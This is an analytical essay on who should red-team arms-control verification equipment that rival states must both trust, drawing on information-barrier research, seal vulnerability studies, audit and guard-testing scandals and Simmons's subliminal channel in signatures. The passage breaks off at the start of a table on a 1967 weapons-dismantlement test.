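# Who Should Red-Team Verification Systems That Two Rival States Must Both Trust

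## What a red team tests when two rivals share a verification system

Arms-control verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Usually the state under inspection, the host, makes a declaration, for instance that a certain container holds a nuclear warhead awaiting dismantlement. The other state, the inspecting side, sends people and instruments to check it. Much of the technical literature calls the inspecting side the monitoring party. The host may open up a weapon, a whole site or a data centre. The verification system consists of the equipment and the procedures for using it.

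Rivals who share a verification system have good reason to suspect it. A host could rig the instruments so that a violation looks like compliance, and an inspecting side could rig them to spy. So before either state relies on the system, an authorized red team has to attack it, and both states have to believe what the team reports. That trust is hard to secure because the attackers may well work for one of the two states.

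### The green-light box

A verification system could be a sealed box with a radiation detector inside. The host's staff place a closed container beside the box while an inspector watches. A green light comes on if the container holds a warhead, and a red light comes on if it doesn't. The box gives out no other information.

The output is so limited because radiation from a warhead carries information about the materials inside it, which nuclear states guard closely. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that when the material is not secret, as with nuclear waste or spent reactor fuel, the two sides can read the same instrument. They cannot do this with a weapon, so the remedy is an information barrier, which consists of hardware, software and procedures that let a secret measurement produce only an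 agreed, non-secret answer. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, give an example. The amount of plutonium in an object may be secret, but whether it exceeds a threshold the two states agreed in advance need not be, and a light can show whether it does.

Britain and Norway have built something very like the box. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), their working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes two prototypes of a joint design, one from each country. Each paired a germanium detector with an electronic unit whose software compared the gamma-ray energies it recorded with those of the declared material, lit a green or red lamp, and deleted the data at once. The countries tried both prototypes in June 2009 in an exercise in Norway, where they swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons,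 played the host dismantling a bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

A green lamp on those prototypes meant only that the declared type of radioactive material was present, not that there was a warhead inside. A later version measured real plutonium and, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), checked whether the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, was above an agreed threshold. Passing that check still does not show that the plutonium is in a weapon. In the talk *NWS and NNWS* (2011), Høibråten, a chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, listed this as the remaining "initialisation problem" of confirming that the item the host first presents is the weapon it declared. The two governments also stress that their box is a research tool and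 that using it in the field would be challenging. These limits matter little to the question of who should attack such a box, so this section uses the example of a light that simply means "warhead".

### Leak flaws and hiding flaws

*Information barriers and authentication*, another Los Alamos paper, sets two conditions for a barrier. No classified information may reach the inspecting side, and the inspecting side must be convinced that the non-secret output accurately represents the secret input. The host addresses the first through certification, in which it assures itself that the equipment will not leak its secrets (and, in practice, that it is safe to have near a weapon). The inspecting side addresses the second through authentication, in which it assures itself that the equipment reports accurately. Usage varies, and Kouzes and Fuller (2001) note in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems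 for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material, has typically reserved "authentication" for the validity of data and used "vulnerability assessment" for assurance about equipment.

A hiding flaw lets the host make a violation look like compliance. The standard example is a hidden switch. The host supplies the green-light box with a few extra instructions buried in its software. The box works correctly in every test, but on the day of the real measurement a technician gives a prearranged signal, and the lamp turns green in front of a container of scrap metal. Kouzes and Fuller warn that functional testing cannot reveal a feature that someone triggers selectively, and that limited resources rule out an exhaustive search for one.

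A flaw that helps a host hide something can also be accidental. Kouzes and Fuller list inadvertent design errors among the things authentication has to find, and a host that discovers such an error can exploit it just as well as one it planted. The flaw can also lie outside the equipment. In December 2010, Britain and Norway ran another exercise, with Norway inspecting a British facility. The inspectors knew little about the building where the detector would stand. They began to ask whether the host could spoof the measurement, and they never arrived at a suitable inspection strategy.

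A leak flaw lets the inspecting side learn secrets that the agreement was supposed to protect. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a short presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of a box that counts radiation until it has enough for a verdict. A stronger source reaches that point sooner, so an inspector who times the lamp learns something about the source's strength. Tolk also recommends that the host check for radio emissions, sound and stray high-frequency signals on the cables. MacArthur and colleagues add memory to the list, since no component should still hold anything secret once the power is off.

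The barrier that protects the host also hides evidence from the inspecting side. MacArthur and colleagues themselves note that some non-secret information has to come out, or the inspecting side has no grounds for confidence.

Physically inspecting a verification device has limits. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), which proposes a barrier made of analogue electronics, digital circuitry with features smaller than a micron cannot currently be fully inspected. Kouzes and Fuller suggested in 2001 that designers might prefer an older, simpler processor to a faster one with unnecessary features. Software is also hard to check. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, written at Sandia in 2019, reports that many of the tools for checking whether a program or circuit does what its specification requires,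 and nothing more, were still being researched or did not exist.

### Why both sides want the last private look

Either side could change the box if left alone with it for an afternoon. The host therefore wants to finish its certification and then prevent unsupervised access until the measurement is over, because an inspector might add a transmitter. The inspecting side also wants to be the last to have private access, because the host might add a switch. MacArthur and colleagues expect both parties to insist on the last private inspection, but only one can have it. Brotz therefore treats whoever last had sole control of a piece of equipment as its supplier, even if the equipment is an ordinary commercial product.

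When the item is a real weapon, the host has the advantage in access to the equipment. The measurement takes place in the host's building, and Kouzes and Fuller treat it as a fixed condition that the inspecting side never has the last private access before a classified measurement. Tolk rules out taking a system away for laboratory examination once it has measured something sensitive. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that, after use, every module of their own prototype could be available for checks except the one that processes the data, which is an obvious place for a hidden switch.

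The inspecting side has some leverage. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical copies, from which the inspecting side picks one at random to use and another to take home. Most importantly, either party can veto the design, so a system that fails to satisfy both will never be used. MacArthur and colleagues therefore argue that the two sides' needs count equally, even though the host demands total confidence that nothing leaks and the inspecting side demands only "appropriate" confidence that the result is right.

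The two sides largely agree on what they want from the design itself. MacArthur and colleagues drew up a list of design principles for each process, and most items appear on both lists: simplicity, modularity, open design, no function beyond the minimum, and complete documentation. Each party also refuses "black boxes" from the other, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element it does not fully understand. They disagree mainly over custody. A red team's report on the equipment therefore has two readers, either of whom can stop the project, and each worries about what happened to the equipment when they were not present.

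### When each state is both host and inspecting side

Limits on nuclear weapons between two states have historically been reciprocal. Each state cuts its own arsenal and inspects the other's, so each is sometimes the host and sometimes the inspector. MacArthur and colleagues think this encourages restraint, because a host tempted to take unfair advantage of its role knows that it will soon be the inspector.

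A shared design can also tempt a state to keep quiet about flaws it finds. Suppose one state's engineers discover a hiding flaw in the green-light box. The state should want the flaw fixed for when it inspects, since the rival may already be using it, but it could also use the flaw itself when it hosts. A leak flaw reverses the roles, endangering the state's secrets when it hosts and exposing the rival's when it inspects. Whether the state gains by reporting either flaw depends on which role matters more to it and whether it thinks the rival has found the flaw.

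Some agreements lack this symmetry. Brotz notes that in a treaty with many members, a state may inspect without ever hosting an inspection. A country with no warheads, such as Norway, has no warhead inspections of its own to cheat on, though it could still gain information from a leak.

### How red-teaming differs from testing and inspection

A red team is a group authorized to attack a system as an adversary would, so that its owners can find and fix the flaws. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a Sandia training course (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), defines red teaming as authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. "Adversary-based" means that the team takes on the goals, knowledge, skills and tools of a particular opponent, and the course tells managers always to ask "Secure from whom?" The green-light box has two adversaries, a host who wants a false green light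 and an inspector who wants the secret measurement, and a red team needs to play both. For seals and safeguards equipment, the work is usually called vulnerability assessment, which means finding ways to defeat a device and demonstrating that they work. Robbins and colleagues list that as a separate type of assessment, but the distinction is not strict.

Quality testing has a narrower aim, to find out whether the box works when nobody is cheating. Engineers put a known source in front of it and expect a green light, then remove the source and expect a red one. Such tests catch bad designs, faulty assembly and broken parts. The British and Norwegian prototypes went through an agreed test programme before the 2009 exercise, and both worked during it. But the inspectors in that exercise did not authenticate the host's equipment, although the two countries worked on some authentication issues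 in their separate project on the box. Running well for several days is decent evidence that the prototypes were soundly engineered, but it is no evidence about whether they contained hidden switches.

"Inspection" here can mean either the visit, in which the inspecting side uses the box to check the host, or the examination of the box itself, in which engineers compare it with its drawings or with a trusted copy. Brotz describes a chain of such comparisons, from the agreed requirements to the circuit diagram to the finished board, to show that the equipment has every agreed function and no others. This demanding work would expose many hidden switches, but it can still miss a leak in the agreed design. If the drawings specify that the box stops counting as soon as it has enough data, a box built exactly to them will reveal the strength of the source. A red team starts from what a cheat would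 want and looks for any route to it, through the design, the built object, or the procedures around it.

A red team produces either a description of flaws or a clean report stating that the team found no serious flaw. A clean report is only as good as the search behind it. Robbins and colleagues warn that red teaming may be the wrong choice for a manager who is "not prepared for an extreme answer". Governments that have already announced a treaty may be in that position.

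### Independent of whom

Everyone wants an independent red team, but independence can mean several things. The team may be independent of the designer, so that it has no stake in the system being good. Robbins and colleagues recommend this to any manager who has the choice. The team may be financially independent, so that nobody who would profit from a clean report controls its budget. The checklist from Robbins and colleagues has managers ask a prospective team whether a conflict of interest exists and how the team knows. Or the team may be independent of both states, so that its members answer to neither government.

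A red team can be independent in one way but not in another. A Sandia team attacking a box from Los Alamos would be independent of the designer, but both laboratories work under contract to the US Department of Energy, and a rival government would simply see the team as American. The British-Norwegian project's official independent observer was VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation based in London. VERTIC belonged to neither government, but it had helped to start the project with the British Ministry of Defence and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority. Høibråten's slides show that the money came from the Ministry of Defence, itself an active participant, and from the Norwegian foreign ministry.

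Three groups could red-team a verification system that two rivals must both trust. Each state's own laboratories could attack it separately and in private. Tolk describes roughly this approach when he writes that all parties will perform vulnerability assessments. Engineers from both states could also attack it as a joint team, so that each side sees what the other finds. Or the two states could give it to a neutral third party, perhaps a laboratory in a country outside the agreement or an international body like the IAEA, which MacArthur and colleagues mention as a possible substitute for the inspecting side.

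## Why designers attack their own systems too gently

The engineers who built the green-light box know it better than anyone, but left to themselves they will probably search for flaws too gently. They may not want to find a serious flaw, or they may not know where to look for one. These causes need different remedies. Changing who pays the testers, or who takes the blame for bad news, can help when the will is missing, but it won't help an honest engineer who never thought of the attack.

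### Motive

If a laboratory has spent eight years on a verification system and two governments have announced a treaty that depends on it, a serious flaw would cost the laboratory money, embarrass the officials who approved the design and perhaps delay the signing. These pressures can weaken the search for flaws even if nobody lies. The team can stop a week early, start with the attacks it expects to fail, or list a worrying result as further work.

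Roger Johnston met this reluctance as an assessor, attacking security devices with the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos. In *Effective Vulnerability Assessments* (2004), he wrote that managers and vendors often don't want an assessment because it uncovers problems. They tend to see a fix as a shameful admission of past negligence and to treat the assessors as the threat. Johnston was writing from experience of security programmes in general and had not surveyed treaty laboratories.

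Treaties give designers further reasons to test gently. In 2010 Johnston and Warner suggested in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that committed supporters of disarmament can slip into wishful thinking because they want so much to make the world safer. Johnston and Warner also grant that security theater, meaning measures that look protective but hardly hinder a determined adversary, has diplomatic uses. Negotiators can agree on it more easily than on real security, leaders can show it to the public, and it gets inspectors inside facilities, where they may learn a good deal from casual contact. A government could reasonably decide that a weak system is better than none, and would then have little reason to pay for a hard attack on it.

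A tester who wants the treaty to fail can also be too harsh. Suspicions of this kind arose at the Geneva test-ban talks in 1959.

### Blind spots

Even a designer with nothing to gain from a clean report will mostly test the attacks she designed against, because she uses the same list of threats for design and testing. If she worried about radio emissions, she shielded the case and planned a test for emissions. If it never occurred to her that an inspector might time the lamp, the design has no protection against timing and the test plan has no check for it.

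Johnston saw the same habit in security managers, who thought mostly about threats they already had measures against. Johnston and Warner believe that an engineer's training makes it worse. In their experience, engineers think of the opponent as nature and random failure, when it is really a person who attacks intelligently and in secret. Engineers also like equipment that is easy to service and has many options, and these features tend to make it easier to attack. Johnston and Warner offer no data for this, but it is consistent with the difference between quality testing and red-teaming.

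In *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a set of slides for a talk in Moscow, Johnston mainly advises assessors to look beyond the attacks on the designer's list. They should look hard at unstated assumptions and at the features that everyone admires, since serious flaws are often there. They should attack the whole system, because attacks often come at the interfaces between parts. He wants the team to include people who are predisposed to find trouble, such as rule benders and wise guys.

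Outsiders have blind spots too, though probably different ones, and they lack the designers' knowledge. Insiders do sometimes find serious flaws, as the mathematician Gustavus Simmons did at Sandia. Johnston has his assessors interview a device's makers, but also remember that the makers may have an idealised view of how people use it. So there is a good case for letting designers brief a red team, though there is also a case against letting them choose the attacks or decide when the search is over.

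### What a clean report is worth

A gentle search matters because readers can't detect it from a clean report. Strong and weak teams can both report no serious flaws, so how much that result should reassure readers depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed.

Suppose that 50 of 100 verification systems have a serious flaw, and that no team ever reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist. A strong team that finds serious flaws 80% of the time will catch 40 of the 50 flawed systems and miss 10. It will give clean reports to those 10 and to the 50 sound systems. Ten of these 60 reports are wrong, so a system with a clean report from this team still has a 17% chance of a serious flaw, down from 50% before testing.

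If 50 of 100 systems are flawed and a gentle team catches only 20% of the flawed ones, it finds 10 and misses 40. It then issues 90 clean reports, 40 of them wrong. A system with a clean report therefore still has a 44% chance of being flawed, only slightly below the 50% chance before testing.

Now suppose the reader can't tell which team did the work and thinks the two equally likely. We can model this by giving each team half of the systems, including half of the flawed ones. The strong team catches 20 of its 25 flawed systems and the gentle team catches 5, so 25 flawed systems pass along with the 50 sound ones.

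| Who did the test | Flawed systems caught | Flawed systems missed | Clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team (finds 80%) | 40 | 10 | 60 | 10/60 = 17% |
| Gentle team (finds 20%) | 10 | 40 | 90 | 40/90 = 44% |
| Reader can't tell which | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25/75 = 33% |

If *p* is the chance of a flaw before testing and *d* is the chance that the team finds it, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

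The 33% is slightly above the midpoint between 17% and 44% because a clean report is more likely to come from the gentle team, which issues 90 for every 60 from the strong team. A reader who was initially undecided about which team wrote the report should now think it 60% likely to be the gentle team.

These percentages are illustrative, but they show how two states can reasonably disagree about one report. The state whose laboratory did the work may know that the team was strong and put the remaining risk of a flaw at 17%. Its rival can't know that, so it might say 33%, or 44% if it suspects that the laboratory went easy. A clean report from a second gentle team would lower the 44% only to 39% if that team's misses are unrelated to the first's, and not at all if both teams have the same blind spots.

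### Attacks on 244 seals

There is some evidence of how much seal designers miss. A tamper-indicating seal is meant to leave lasting evidence that someone got in. Inspectors use seals to protect containers, and their own instruments, between visits. An attacker defeats a seal by opening the container and resealing it, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected.

Johnston reported results for 244 government and commercial seal designs, both mechanical and electronic, whose costs varied by a factor of 10,000. Over half were in use for critical applications, and about 19%, or some 46 designs, played a role in nuclear safeguards. The mean attack time, counting only time at the container, was 1.4 minutes, and the median was 43 seconds. The team took a mean of 2.3 hours to work out a successful attack, but the median was 12 minutes, so a minority of difficult designs must account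 for much of the mean.

Across 393 attacks, attack time correlated only weakly with a seal's cost (0.10) and level of technology (0.19), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2005), an earlier paper by the team (Johnston, Warner and colleagues), reported at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world, all of which the team had defeated quickly.

If a stranger can typically think of a working attack in 12 minutes, the maker probably didn't search very hard, or searched in the wrong places. The figures don't show which, and Johnston does not report what the makers had tested. The team also judged its own attacks, and a newcomer with less practice would surely take longer. A seal is much simpler than an information barrier, so nobody should expect to defeat a barrier in 43 seconds.

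The figures may overstate the seals' security in one respect. Johnston and colleagues stress that treaty monitoring has an unusual adversary, a state that owns the site and can apply national resources to cheating. Inspectors may have to stand and watch while the facility's staff attach the seal. Yet few seals, if any, were designed with a dishonest installer in mind.

### Two rules for assessors

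Johnston drew several rules from this work, two of which bear on who should attack a verification system. The first bars anyone with a conflict of interest, including the device's inventor, developer, promoter, vendor or manufacturer. The second requires the sponsor to reject any assessment that finds no vulnerabilities and have different assessors repeat the work. Johnston argues that such an assessment is useless because undiscovered vulnerabilities always exist.

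Barring designers from attacking their own systems addresses their motive to go easy and, by bringing in new people, some of their blind spots. Under Johnston's rule, someone else should attack the more than 20 new seals that his own team had devised, which he presents as more secure than the usual kind. But the rule concerns stakes in the product, not nationality, so a second laboratory of the same state would satisfy it.

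If almost every system is flawed, the arithmetic supports rejecting every finding of zero flaws. Suppose 95 of the 100 imaginary systems are flawed. A strong team misses 19 of them and gives clean reports to those and to the 5 sound systems, so 79% of its clean reports are wrong. For the gentle team the figure is 94%. The closer the prior chance of a flaw is to certainty, the less a clean report reveals about the device and the more likely it is that the team missed something. Johnston's results make the premise plausible for seals. It is less obvious for a very simple box that both states designed to do one thing, at least if only serious flaws count.

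The rule also gives teams a reason to pad their reports, since they know their employer will throw out an empty one. A team can list a label that peels too easily, or an attack that would work only if the inspectors were away for a month. It can also invent a fault. A gentle team could satisfy the rule this way with little effort and look thorough. Johnston's rule counts vulnerabilities of any size, but a report is clean if it lists no *serious* ones. A report with nine trivial faults therefore satisfies the rule and is still clean, with all the uncertainty in the table above.

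Johnston wants the report to grade each attack as theoretical, partially demonstrated, fully demonstrated or practised to perfection. He also wants it to give the time, cost, skills and access each attack needs, with samples of the defeated device where practical. These requirements would make it hard to pass off invented findings, but they are a weaker check on trivial ones, since an attack can work perfectly and still be unimportant.

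The rule is also hard to apply in a treaty. Johnston says that assessments have no clear end point and that no device should "pass" one. But the host has to either certify the box or refuse to, and the inspecting side has to decide whether it can authenticate the box. A state that wanted to escape its commitments could demand another round after every clean report. It seems better to respond to a clean report by examining the team, its time and its methods than by rejecting the report automatically.

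### A harsh verdict on information barriers

By 2010 Johnston and Warner had moved to Argonne National Laboratory, and they applied this way of thinking to information barriers. They set out three problems: reliability, secrecy, and whether inspectors can believe the results even if the inspected state built, controls and operates the barrier. They thought reliability and secrecy were difficult but solvable, and suspected that believability might have no solution.

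Johnston and Warner also thought that researchers had worked on the wrong problems. Most of the effort, they wrote, had gone into reliability and secrecy. Work on believability had concentrated on software integrity, data encryption and authentication, hidden switches and secure containers. They did not consider software, encryption or hidden switches the most likely routes for an attack, and they thought the interest in secure containers showed a basic misunderstanding of the problem. If they are right, designers worry about hidden switches partly because of their own blind spots. They do not name the more likely routes, which makes their claim hard to check, although one of their general warning signs is attention to software at the expense of physical security.

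To support this judgement, they used a list of 25 attributes that, in their experience, accompany security theater. These include urgency to field something, heavy past spending, great confidence among the promoters, a conflict of interest, and no close examination by people with a hacker's mentality. They judged that 17 of the 25 applied to past, present and future work on information barriers, a score of 68%. Seals scored 64%. The rule that two people must be present near certain nuclear materials, which they included for comparison, scored 24%. They concluded that information barriers, if ever fielded, have a high probability of being little more than security theater "unless great care is taken".

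The percentages are judgements, not measurements. Johnston and Warner wrote the list, decided which attributes applied and gave each the same weight. No independent rater repeated the exercise, and they say themselves that the assignments are open to debate. Some attributes, such as urgency or an application so difficult that total security may be impossible, would fit almost any new treaty device, good or bad. Johnston and Warner claim that the attributes predict fairly reliably which devices will prove easy to attack, but they give no figures to support this. The paper also reports no attack on an actual barrier. The two had broken many security devices, and their profession is finding fault. Their warning that developers call in outside attackers too late, when the design is too expensive or too embarrassing to change, deserves weight because it is where their experience is strongest.

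### Auditors in Gujarat

The best-measured evidence on motive comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certificates.

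Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
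- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate they were.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when in fact 59% did, according to a research summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the limit.

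For particulates, a clean audit was almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, at least 56% of the plants with a clean audit (52 of every 93) were over it too, compared with 59% of all plants. In terms of the earlier calculation, these auditors found at most 12% of the violations.

Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

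A state laboratory that tests its own government's equipment faces the same basic conflict, since one party chooses the tester, pays it and wants a pass. The trial is strong evidence that such an arrangement can corrupt reports even where formal safeguards exist, and that changing the incentives can repair much of the damage quickly. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, although their summary is more hopeful. A state laboratory does not compete on price for each job, so the pressure on it is probably weaker and slower to act.

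The Gujarat repair would be hard to copy between rival states. It relied on a regulator with authority over both the plants and the auditors, and no one has the authority to assign two rivals' testers and hold the money. Rechecking the testers' work would also be less effective. A pollution reading is suspect if a second one, taken soon afterwards at the same spot, is far higher. But when a second red team finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy or dishonest, or it may have searched hard and been unlucky. The trial also offers no evidence about blind spots, because the auditors knew how to measure smoke.

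### Guards who knew the test

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon components for the US Department of Energy. Its guards, who worked for the contractor Wackenhut, were tested with mock attacks. On 26 June 2003 they won all four scenarios, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious and called in the department's internal watchdog.

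The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) concluded that two guards had viewed simulations of all four scenarios the day before taking part in the tests. Both denied that this affected what they did, but the investigators called the results tainted and unreliable. They interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, including advance word of which building and wall the attackers would choose. The investigators found this testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it, and two contractor employees named by witnesses denied it. Staff of Wackenhut, the security contractor, had also helped plan the tests of the company's performance, which partly determined its fee.

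The news account *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* describes a 2012 inspection at Y-12 that followed a security breach there. The government emailed a test of the guards to the plant's main contractor without explicitly telling it to keep the test secret. The test reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid". The inspector general doubted their claim that they had not meant to cheat but could not disprove it.

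Officials can also weaken a test openly by restricting the attackers. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2001), a report by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes a complaint from the Energy Department's own oversight office that it had become "customary" to limit the weapons and tools of simulated attackers. These limits could make the guards look more effective than they were. The Project is an advocacy group, but the complaint came from inside the department.

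A different conflict arose at civilian nuclear power plants, which are regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC wanted better mock attackers, because those in its pilot exercises did not always perform like a credible, well-trained force. Industry representatives preferred that each plant keep its own team. They worried that a single professional team would eventually become more skilled than the attackers that plants were officially required to withstand. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry association, gave the contract for a single team to Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's plants.

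Members of Congress and public interest groups objected, and the company and the institute agreed to some separation. The attackers' manager would report directly to the chief executive, the team would include guards from other firms, and no member would attack their own plant. NRC staff chose the targets, approved the attack plans, watched the exercises and decided the results. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) judged these steps reasonable and reported no irregularities in the three exercises its investigators observed. It also concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the guards and the attackers, and that the NRC could not enforce the voluntary commitments. In March 2006 the manager responsible for keeping the two sides apart moved to an operations post elsewhere in the company.

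The Y-12 case applies to state laboratories more directly than the Gujarat trial in one way, because Y-12, like the American weapons laboratories, is an Energy Department site run by a contractor. A verification laboratory could spoil a test in much the same manner, by telling the designers which attacks to expect or by giving the red team a specially prepared unit. But a mock battle has a clear result, since the guards either stop the attackers or fail to, while a search for flaws in a device does not. The site manager at Y-12 grew suspicious because he had an independent forecast that the guards would lose. Someone who reads a report of no flaws in a verification system usually has no forecast to compare it with.

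The power-plant case is weaker evidence about cheating, since the investigators found none, but it is better evidence about whether outsiders will trust a test. The NRC had staff on site and full control of the scenarios, yet its choice of contractor still drew protests from Congress. A rival state would have much less access to the other side's laboratories than Congress had to the NRC, and more reason to suspect cheating.

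## Testing by each state's own laboratories

When each state's own laboratories attack the shared equipment in private, the rival learns only what the other government decides to tell it, which is a serious weakness. Two rivals would probably still do some private testing whatever else they agreed to, because neither would put equipment beside its warheads on the other's word.

National laboratories have skills that are hard to find elsewhere. The people who build warheads know what a fake would have to imitate and which faint signals would reveal a secret, and they hold security clearances. A tester may have to put a real warhead in front of the green-light box and record everything that comes out to see whether it leaks secrets, and no state would let a foreigner do that.

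A laboratory also has good reason to look hard for problems in equipment that the rival built or had alone for a while. For an American laboratory in the 1970s, exposing a Soviet trick would have been a triumph. This motive doesn't extend to the work of the laboratory's own country, where exposing a mistake might have embarrassed a colleague.

### A hidden message in a missile count

Simmons's discovery at Sandia shows what a state's own laboratory can do. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) writes that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The locations had to stay secret because an attacker who knew them could aim only at the full silos.

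According to Klaus Schmeh, who writes about codes on ScienceBlogs, the United States would keep 100 missiles and move them among the silos by truck, with dummy loads to confuse anyone watching. Each silo would contain a sealed unit that could detect a missile. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would transmit "missile" or "no missile", and more than 100 "missile" replies would prove a violation. The American company TRW was to develop the technology with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking service.

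The Soviets needed to know that the Americans had not forged the units' answers. So each answer would carry a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that others can check. The Soviets would build the module that produced the signatures. The Americans would handle every answer on its way out and could confirm that it contained only the agreed message.

The experts had already approved this protocol when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware but was not responsible for the cryptography. Simmons soon saw that a signature could itself carry a message.

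In a toy example, the public key is 15 and the number 4 stands for "missile". A valid signature on 4 is any number whose square leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The numbers below 15 that qualify are 2, 7, 8 and 13. For example, 7 × 7 is 49, which is 3 × 15 with 4 left over. An American official who checks the signature gets 4 whichever of these numbers the unit sends, and correctly concludes that the message is "missile" and the signature is valid.

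But the Soviet builders could have decided beforehand that 2 means 00, 7 means 01, 8 means 10 and 13 means 11. Each answer then carries two hidden bits, so five answers carry ten. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of 1,000 silos its own number.

With a key as small as 15, anyone can list the four signatures and notice that the unit has a choice. A real key would be the product of primes too large for anyone else to factor, and computing these square roots without the factors is impractical. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a one-bit version with two secret keys and one public key. A message encrypted with either secret key decrypts to the same text under the public key, so the sender uses the first secret key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1.

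Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Each hidden bit takes the place of one bit of authentication, which weakens the protection against forgery. He wrote that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. The host could therefore test such a unit for years and see only correct answers with valid signatures.

Later signature schemes made it easier to hide messages in signatures. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues describe a scheme in which each signature depends partly on a random number. A device can keep drawing random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match its hidden message, which takes about a thousand tries on average. They point out that even a few bits per signature could reveal a silo's location over time.

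According to Schmeh, the NSA responded that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The agency may have been right, but it had helped develop the protocol and so was judging a flaw in its own work. The United States never used the scheme. Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw he had found.

Most of the details come from Simmons, who wrote his history nearly twenty years after the event. Schmeh could not tell from it exactly how the attack worked, and he says that some illustrations come from old notes that Simmons no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers objected that SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement in the story, did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with another American missile, the MX.

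It is also unclear how a Soviet module would have determined its own location, since in Schmeh's version only the Americans knew which serial number belonged to which silo. Anderson and colleagues say that the weakness lay in a scheme based on discrete logarithms, whereas the first secure example that Simmons published relied on the difficulty of factoring. They repeat the silo story but cite Simmons for it.

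The central claim is better supported. The mathematics holds regardless of what happened in 1978. Simmons's 1985 paper, written much closer to the event, also traces the subliminal channel to treaty verification, although it refers to a ban on nuclear tests and does not mention missiles.

If the account is broadly right, a specialist in the host's own laboratory found a flaw that could leak information, which the designers and their reviewers had missed. He had not worked on the design and had good reason to suspect a Soviet module. But Sandia saw the protocol only because it was working on the hardware, and a less curious engineer in the same job would have had no reason to examine the signatures.

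### One country on both sides

A state can also rehearse a whole inspection at home, with some of its people as hosts and others as inspectors. The United States did this in 1967 with Field Test 34, after offering to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Each country would destroy nuclear weapons to supply the material. Before letting Soviet inspectors watch the destruction, the government wanted to know whether inspectors could tell that the weapons were real and how much secret information they would learn.

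The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's official report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes the test. It ran from June to October 1967 at four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then made the country's nuclear weapons. The plants dismantled 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches. The 26 inspectors came from the Defense Department, and all but one were serving officers. They had ten days of training and worked in teams of two or four.

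The planners expected inspectors to recognise one of the four kinds of fake as soon as they could use a Geiger counter, another with a more precise radiation detector, and a third only with X-rays. They expected the fourth, a training version of the Hawk missile's warhead with a mock nuclear device inside, to pass every check. The teams had four levels of access, each adding to the one before.

| Access level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Real weapons correctly called real | Fakes correctly called fake | Classified items exposed at this level in the whole test |
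|---|---|---|---|---|
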